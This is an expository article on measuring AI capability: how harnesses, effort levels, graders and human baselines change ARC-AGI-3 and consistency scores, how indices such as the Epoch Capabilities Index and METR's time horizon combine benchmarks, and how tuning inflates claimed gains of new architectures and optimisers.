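OpenAI described the effect of these features in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving it a record of moves with brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also produced about a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again at each move. OpenAI didn't give separate scores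 for the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### The same model at six effort levels

Developers often let users choose an effort level, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels with both harnesses. Each cost below is for a whole run on the semi-private games, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
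|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the provider adapter, reasoning effort made little difference. The six scores are within 3.2 points of each other, and ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the 99.9% at high effort may be the result of a slightly lucky run. With the standard harness, more effort usually helped a lot, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

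More effort also tended to make the runs cheaper, likely because a model that plans well needs fewer moves, and each move requires another paid request.

Later models show similar gaps. The standard scores below, and the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
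| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that gives one score per model without naming the harness. It is far above Fable's standard score, so it probably came from the adapter. The choice of harness therefore changes which model ranks first. But the adapter scores are so close to the maximum that their order means little, while the models' scores on the standard harness still differ clearly.

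Not reporting the harness can also make progress look faster than it was. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% but omits how the model was connected to the games. According to TNW, many news reports, including its own, then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

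Sol's 38.3% is not a good comparison for the 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. Its technical paper describes the hidden games as harder than the public ones, but its testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

### A common interface or a native one

The main argument for the standard harness is that it tests every provider's model under the same conditions. If each company supplied its own software, a higher score could come from better software rather than a better model. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

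Its designers especially wanted to exclude harnesses that contain people's solutions, such as the hand-made one that took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game. The Decoder reports that the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game, so the strategies people had built into the harness did not transfer.

OpenAI argues for testing models the way people use them. It trains its models to reason privately with access to their earlier reasoning, and they work that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A harness that deletes this reasoning therefore tests the models under conditions they were not trained for and customers rarely encounter. There was also a dispute about whether the common interface was neutral. According to The Decoder, it centred on whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked some features.

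The objection to hand-made harnesses doesn't apply to retained reasoning and compaction, because neither contains any knowledge of the games. The adapter's 99.9% is therefore good evidence that Astra can learn such games when it has access to its earlier thinking. The standard setup is harder, because the model must also condense what it has learned into notes. Its score is better for comparing companies, though it may favour models whose training included more note-taking. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which is more informative than reporting only one.

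### Tools and budgets

Tools can change what a test measures. An agent that can run code can write a program to find a route through a maze instead of working it out itself. ARC Prize leaves code execution off unless it says otherwise, and does not enable web search, which could leak the semi-private tasks.

A budget limits how much test-time compute a model can use. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within a $10,000 limit, and a configuration with 172 times as much compute scored 87.5% (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). Each doubling of compute therefore added about 1.6 percentage points on average, so one model's small lead over another may mean little if it had a much larger budget.

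ARC Prize's policy still caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more. Entries in its competition have stricter limits. For ARC-AGI-2, Frieder had four L4 graphics processors and twelve hours.

Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in cost. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the index at about 15% of the cost per task. A company with thousands of tasks a day would care more about this saving than about a one-point lead.

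### One success or success every time

If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, and its tries are independent, then over k tries

Pr(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pr(success every time) = p^k.

A model that is right 70% of the time succeeds at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. It succeeds all five times with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k.

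Whether it matters more that a model succeeds at least once in several attempts or every time depends on the use. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one correct proof, because the checker will reject incorrect ones. A company that uses a model to pay invoices needs it to be right every time, since nobody may notice an error until after the money has been sent.

In practice, tries are often not independent. If a model always solves the same 70% of questions and never solves the rest, it scores 70% on both measures, however many tries it gets. A single-try score can't distinguish this model from one that has a 70% chance of solving each question.

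### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency with 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that test the same skill but change details such as names or layout.

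The team gave each question to 18 models six times, without tools. Their main measure is the chance that a model gets a whole family right when it answers each of the four questions four times, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. For a question with c correct answers out of six, the estimated chance that four tries all succeed is

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. With five correct answers out of six, the chance is 5/15, or a third. A model that makes one mistake in 24 tries at a family therefore scores 33% on it, compared with 96% on ordinary accuracy.

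The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if they got it right on all 16 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would get all 16 tries right on only about 61% of questions, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain questions.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail because they lack the ability, since the top models solved nearly every family at least once. This is too generous, because a model gets credit for a family if it answers any one of the four questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on individual questions hardly varied between tries. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of them, and right all four times on 97.5%. Most of its lost points came from about 11 questions that it nearly always got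 wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions that it sometimes answered correctly. A majority vote over several tries could fix many of the inconsistent answers, but not the questions a model always failed.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its consistency score by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3.1 on vision questions.

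The team kept only questions that at least one of the models used for selection got wrong, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Most of the 18 models came out after that selection, so the questions did not target them directly, but they still concentrate on known weaknesses.

### Models as graders

In ARC-AGI, a program can check whether a grid matches or a player has won. Written answers are harder to score, and researchers increasingly use another language model to do it. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro received each question, the correct answer or a marking guide, and the tested model's response, and returned yes or no.

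A grader may favour models from its own company. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this risk, because Google built this benchmark and its grader is a Google model. OpenAI models took the top two places, which makes a large bias unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Graders that compare two answers can also prefer the longer one, or the one they see first.

To check the grading, the team had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. This review can catch answers that the grader wrongly rejected, but not those it wrongly accepted. Claude also sorted the errors by cause, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. The two models put the share of visual errors at 73% and 72%, but differed more on the share of near misses, a vaguer category (40% and 32%).

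Human graders can also be unreliable. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a computing education study in which 28 graders using the same marking guide almost never agreed, and were inconsistent even when they re-marked answers they had already marked. Researchers should therefore test any grader on a sample of answers whose correct marks are well established, including answers that the grader accepted.

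### Fair comparisons with people

A human baseline depends on the test conditions, just as a model's score does. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize recruited members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus a bonus for each game they completed. Participants tried about nine games per session, spending around ten minutes on each, and had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

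Neither harness reproduces the human test exactly. People remember why they made their last move, so the provider adapter is closer to the human conditions in that respect than the standard harness. But Astra could also keep written notes, which the people could not.

A comparison with humans also depends on which people are counted. The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-3 is for successful players, whereas OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, which is about 62 points below the first figure but only about 10 points below the second.

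For *Humanity's First Exam*, four people answered each original question at their own pace, with pen and paper but no calculator or web search. They got 90.8% of answers right on the questions in the final test, even though the team had removed any question that fewer than three of the four had solved. The best models therefore did better than individual people on a single try. Nobody tested the people on the variants or asked them to repeat a question. If their mistakes were independent and the variants equally hard, a person would get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time, so the top models' 86% is no evidence that they are less consistent than people. However, people found the visual questions easier than the mathematical ones, the reverse of the pattern for models.

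### What a result must report

Anyone who publishes a score should state the following. Astra's 99.9% serves as the example.

- **Model and settings:** GPT-6 Astra at high effort.
- **Harness:** the provider adapter, with hidden reasoning preserved and long conversations compacted.
- **Tools:** which ones the model could use, including code execution and web search.
- **Tasks:** the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, not the public ones.
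- **Budget:** $18,817 at retail prices, along with any limits on time, hardware or actions.
- **Tries:** one run, with no averaging. If there were several, the report should say whether the score is the average, the best or the share of tasks solved every time.
- **Scoring:** the number of actions compared with a human baseline, counted by a program. If a model did the grading, the report should name it, say how often it was wrong in a check, and explain how refusals and unfinished answers counted.
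- **Human comparison:** the median among paid members of the public who completed each level, without a code interpreter or scratch pad, and how many others failed.

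## Combining many benchmarks into one measure of progress

A benchmark stops showing progress once it saturates, as MMLU nearly had by late 2025. New benchmarks can't measure progress among older models, because those models fail them completely. GPT-2 was much better than the first GPT, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Tracking progress over many years therefore requires combining benchmarks.

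### Averaging percentages and ranks

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average the percentages. In this invented example, nobody has tested model C on the hard benchmark.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 10% | 54% |
| B | 86% | 20% | 53% |
| C | 90% | Not tested | 90% |

C has the highest average only because it has no score on the hard benchmark. A is just ahead of B, although B solves twice as many of the hard problems. The average counts a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on the other, which may be wrong.

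Averaging ranks avoids this assumption but creates a different problem. Hardt compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Suppose A beats B on three tasks and loses on two, and then someone adds a weak model, W.

| | Without W | With W |
|---|---|---|
| Order on tasks 1, 2 and 3 | A, B | A, B, W |
| Order on tasks 4 and 5 | B, A | B, W, A |
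| Average rank of A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Average rank of B | 1.6 | 1.6 |

B is now first, although neither A nor B has changed and W comes last overall. Hardt explains in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. The more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to irrelevant changes. If all five tasks had ranked the models in the same order, adding W could not have changed the order of A and B.

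### Item response theory

Examiners face a similar problem when students sit different papers. Item response theory solves it by estimating the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

Pr(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, it is 73% for a student one unit above the difficulty and 88% for a student two units above.

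Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to whole benchmarks. The score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A benchmark with questions of widely varying difficulty has a gentle slope, because scores on it rise gradually.

In an invented example, both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

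1. Model A scores 88% on the easy benchmark. Since σ(2) is 0.88, its capability is 2.
2. A scores 27% on the hard benchmark. Since σ(−1) is 0.27, that benchmark's difficulty is 3.
3. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is also 3.
4. B's predicted score on the easy benchmark is σ(3), or 95%.

A has scores on both benchmarks, so B can be placed on the same scale as everything else. With real data, no set of values reproduces every score exactly, so a program searches for the values that give the smallest overall error.

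The estimates could still depend on which models researchers include. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) checked this for individual questions by estimating their difficulty from 12 models, then re-estimating it with each model left out in turn. On every benchmark, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones. No single model made much difference, although a very different group of models might give different results.

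### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so the fit depends heavily on the links between benchmarks. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense language puzzles, to 0. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

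Epoch AI publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index includes only models with at least four benchmark scores, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says that only differences between models' scores are informative.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record of 170 on a separate index for mathematics, but its 164 on the one for software engineering was below Fable's 167.

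Small leads on the ECI are not very reliable. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 on 23 October, two points above Lee's figure. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how an index ranks models. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI, but the Artificial Analysis index placed Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6 Astra at about 57. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on both indexes, as Hong (2026) reports for the ECI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

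The method has some technical weaknesses. It uses each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are often unavailable, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. It probably also overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. Finally, any contamination in the individual benchmark scores carries over into the combined score.

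Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its scale is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, raises the more basic objection that this follows from the assumptions of the statistical model. In the worked example, going from 50% to 73% and going from 73% to 88% each count as one unit only because the formula uses that particular curve. The objection doesn't much affect how AI models rank, but it weakens claims about how fast they are improving.

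Researchers regularly claim that progress is accelerating. Ho and colleagues found that progress among the best models sped up from about 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that Anthropic's progress on the ECI had also doubled. Even 1.3 times would be an acceleration, provided that a point on the ECI means the same at every level.

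### METR's time horizon

METR's own measure has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It works as follows:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
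2. Each agent makes several attempts at each task, and a program scores them.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results: log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t), where p is the chance of success and t is the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives p = 0.5, so log₂(t) = α/β.

If α is 4.9 and β is 0.7, with time in minutes, then log₂(t) is 7 and the horizon is 128 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 32 minutes. This model is a form of item response theory that uses the time humans take as a proxy for task difficulty.

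According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often misread the horizon as the time an agent can work alone. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

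In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which uses a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time on these tasks was 196.5 days, or about six and a half months, almost the same as on the old tasks (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

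### Running out of long tasks

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval was this wide because the test was nearly saturated. When an agent succeeds on almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The test also has few very long tasks, and the human times for those are more often guesses.

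Choices in the analysis matter more for recent models. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curves from becoming too extreme. This lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

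In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon estimated from tasks that a program can score therefore shouldn't be taken as a measure of research ability in general.

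Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal improvements either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 models on the 228 tasks, letting difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method.

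Nguyen and Fithian estimated models' ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their chart was almost the same as METR's. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of progress in software ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

### Task choice, human timing and extrapolation

METR's main tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so critics ask whether the trend holds elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR (2026) adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee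 in the real world was about two minutes.

The method can also fail altogether. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price should roughly indicate how many hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success. METR's reply on task choice therefore supports rapid progress in several fields, but it rules out quoting a single horizon for AI as a whole.

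The human times are uncertain too. METR's testers are as new to each project as a recent hire or freelancer, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts who already know the work. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on estimates. Testers may also have had too little incentive to do well. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different kind of horizon, which compares a model's success rate with people's. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on that measure would be only 35.9 minutes.

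ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that doubles the length of every task also doubles every horizon, so it leaves the growth rate unchanged. But an error that mainly affects the long tasks could still distort the trend. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

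Extrapolating a trend is riskier than measuring it. METR defends its exponential trend because it fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, without which it cannot estimate where the curve would level off. However, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that tasks longer than those in the current set would follow the same relationship between length and difficulty.

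Forecasts from the trend have been both too low and too high. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought that prediction was much too low. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from ECI scores with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

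Naam's comparison is a good argument against treating a projected horizon as the length of real jobs AI can do. It is a weaker argument against METR's measurements, because METR says an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. Professionals know their projects, and their tasks are messier than METR's.

### Is there one general factor?

The ECI and the time horizon both describe a model with one number, which makes sense only if models that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a way of testing whether a few hidden quantities could explain the correlations between scores.

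Ho and colleagues' formula, which represents a model's capability with one number, explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. That figure is high partly because they had fitted the formula to the same scores. As a stricter test, they used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to estimate how capability relates to the logarithm of the horizon, then tested the relationship on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in those models' horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

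The errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Greg Burnham at Epoch AI had earlier analysed nearly the same data and found a second factor, which he called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

Kearns warns that a strong first factor may mostly track model size, so it doesn't prove that models have one general ability. Kearns's structured capabilities model therefore treats size separately. In it, size influences several capabilities, which produce the benchmark scores along with some random error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

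Kearns also tested how well the structured model predicted performance on tasks left out of the fitting. It was more accurate than observational scaling laws, a rival method that combines size and benchmark scores but doesn't account for measurement error. This is some evidence that separate capabilities carry over to new tasks. It is also a reason not to interpret the ECI as general intelligence, though the ECI can still be useful as an index of overall progress, which can reasonably include gains from size.

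### Matching abilities to demands

A single score also doesn't show why a model fails a particular question. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, the mathematics contest, but that average doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it takes. Ten simple additions, for example, take more work than one but no more mathematical ability.

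Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has no upper limit. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks using written descriptions of the levels. The team then gave the questions to 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on every scale from how its success rate fell as demand rose.

Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. Its average ability is well above the question's average demand, so comparing the averages would wrongly predict success.

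The scales also avoid the problem with the weak model W. The demands come from written descriptions, so adding a model to the comparison cannot change the other models' ability scores. In item response theory, by contrast, a question's estimated difficulty depends on which models were tested on it.

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training to reason step by step improved logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, understanding of people's beliefs. They also found that many benchmarks tested abilities their makers had not intended to measure, or included too narrow a range of difficulty.

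The team trained a simple program to predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly, using the demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. It did better than programs trained directly on the text of the questions, and its advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks. This is a stricter test than Ho and colleagues' because it involves predicting results on individual questions of an unfamiliar kind. But the new questions still came from benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the scales can predict success on a project that takes several days.

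## Separating better methods from more computing power

A rising index shows that models are improving, but not why. A new method may score higher than an older one because its developers trained for longer, used better data, or spent weeks adjusting it while leaving the older method, the baseline, as it was. When researchers repeated some well-known comparisons under equal conditions, much of the reported advantage disappeared.

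### Old designs with better settings

Before training starts, developers have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the strength of each regulariser. Searching for good values is called tuning.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested how much tuning affects comparisons between language models. They compared the LSTM (1997), the Recurrent Highway Network (2016) and NAS, a design that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. They gave each design the same parameter budget, used an automatic tuner to choose its settings, and measured its perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 60 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 60 words, so lower is better.

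| Design, about 24 million parameters | Published perplexity | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Its published figure dates from 2014. A slightly larger LSTM had reached 69.0 by 2016, but that would still have ranked last. The Recurrent Highway Network improved the least, probably because its inventors had already tuned it well.

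Retraining the same model with a different random seed, and so different starting weights, changed its perplexity by about 0.4. Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead over NAS is probably real but small. On a second collection of text, an LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with settings tuned for the first collection and 65.9 with settings tuned for the second. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst designs.

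*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found similar problems in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that people can search for them. Many papers reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. One widely cited paper used a stronger network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network found a matching bird for 48.7% of test images, compared with 41.1% for the competitors' network. Many authors also copied low scores for the old methods from earlier papers instead of running those methods properly, and most chose their settings by looking at test scores.

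Musgrave and colleagues retested 14 methods with the same network, 50 rounds of tuning on separate validation data, and ten final training runs each. On bird photographs, the 2006 method found a correct closest match 68.1% of the time, more often than any newer method. On cars, it did so 81.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the best newer method. The field had made some progress, but far less than its papers reported. Because the retest corrected all the faults at once, it can't show how much each one contributed.

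### Steps in a fair comparison

These cases suggest a procedure for testing a new method against an old one.

1. Change only the method. Keep the network, data, hardware and amount of training the same, unless one of these is what the method changes.
2. Give both methods the same number of tuning runs, each with a range of settings that suits it. Identical settings are not fair if they happen to favour one method.
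3. Choose the settings on validation data, and use the test set only at the end.
4. Decide in advance when training is finished. One method may lead halfway through and lose by the end.
5. Train each method with several random seeds, and compare the difference between methods with the variation between seeds.
6. Remove one component at a time, which researchers call an ablation. When Melis and colleagues removed one regulariser from their larger LSTM, its perplexity rose from 58.3 to 64.5, so the regulariser mattered more than the choice among the three designs. Components can overlap, so it is also worth removing several together.
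7. Repeat the comparison on other tasks and at several model sizes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

### Optimisers that promised to halve training time

An optimiser is the rule that sets how far each weight moves at each training step. AdamW has long been the standard one for language models. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have proposed well over a hundred optimisers and similar methods, most of which hardly anyone uses. The main evidence for each one usually comes from its inventors, who also choose the baselines.

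Small details of the training setup can decide which optimiser scores better, so an author could make either one look better without reporting a false number. In one of Dahl and colleagues' experiments, an older optimiser called Nesterov reached 3.76% error on CIFAR-10, and AdamW reached 4.07%. After a minor change to the last block of the network, Nesterov's error rose to 7.26%, while AdamW's was 4.20%. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training brought Nesterov's error back down to 3.78%.

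Dahl and colleagues designed the AlgoPerf competition to make such choices harder to exploit. It measures how long each method takes, on identical hardware, to reach a fixed score on eight tasks, including translation and speech recognition. In the main division, entrants supply one range of settings for all the tasks. The organisers try five combinations from that range and keep the fastest. They do this five times, with different seeds, and take the median. They also run altered versions of the tasks to catch methods that work only on the originals.

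*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first competition drew 18 entries. The winner of the main division, Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster than a well-tuned relative of AdamW. It was fastest on only two of the eight tasks, but won because it was reliable on most of them. In a second division, for self-tuning methods, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8%. Scoring took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, which would be more than five and a half years on a single such machine.

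Inventors of optimisers for language models had typically reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser, they adjusted one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and continued until no further change helped.

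Much of the speedup reported for alternatives to AdamW came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers had taken its learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. Tuning that one number made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the alternatives. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Their advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon averaged 66.98% on a set of benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.15%.

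Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage has to shrink. They adapted the theoretical rule for setting the learning rate at different network widths to each optimiser. Muon and SOAP then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly vanished. Small errors matter because a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computation needed.

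This is a plausible explanation for the disagreement. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. They also predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) makes that less likely, because it reports that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters and trillions of training tokens. The newer optimisers are probably better than AdamW, but the twofold gain was an overestimate.

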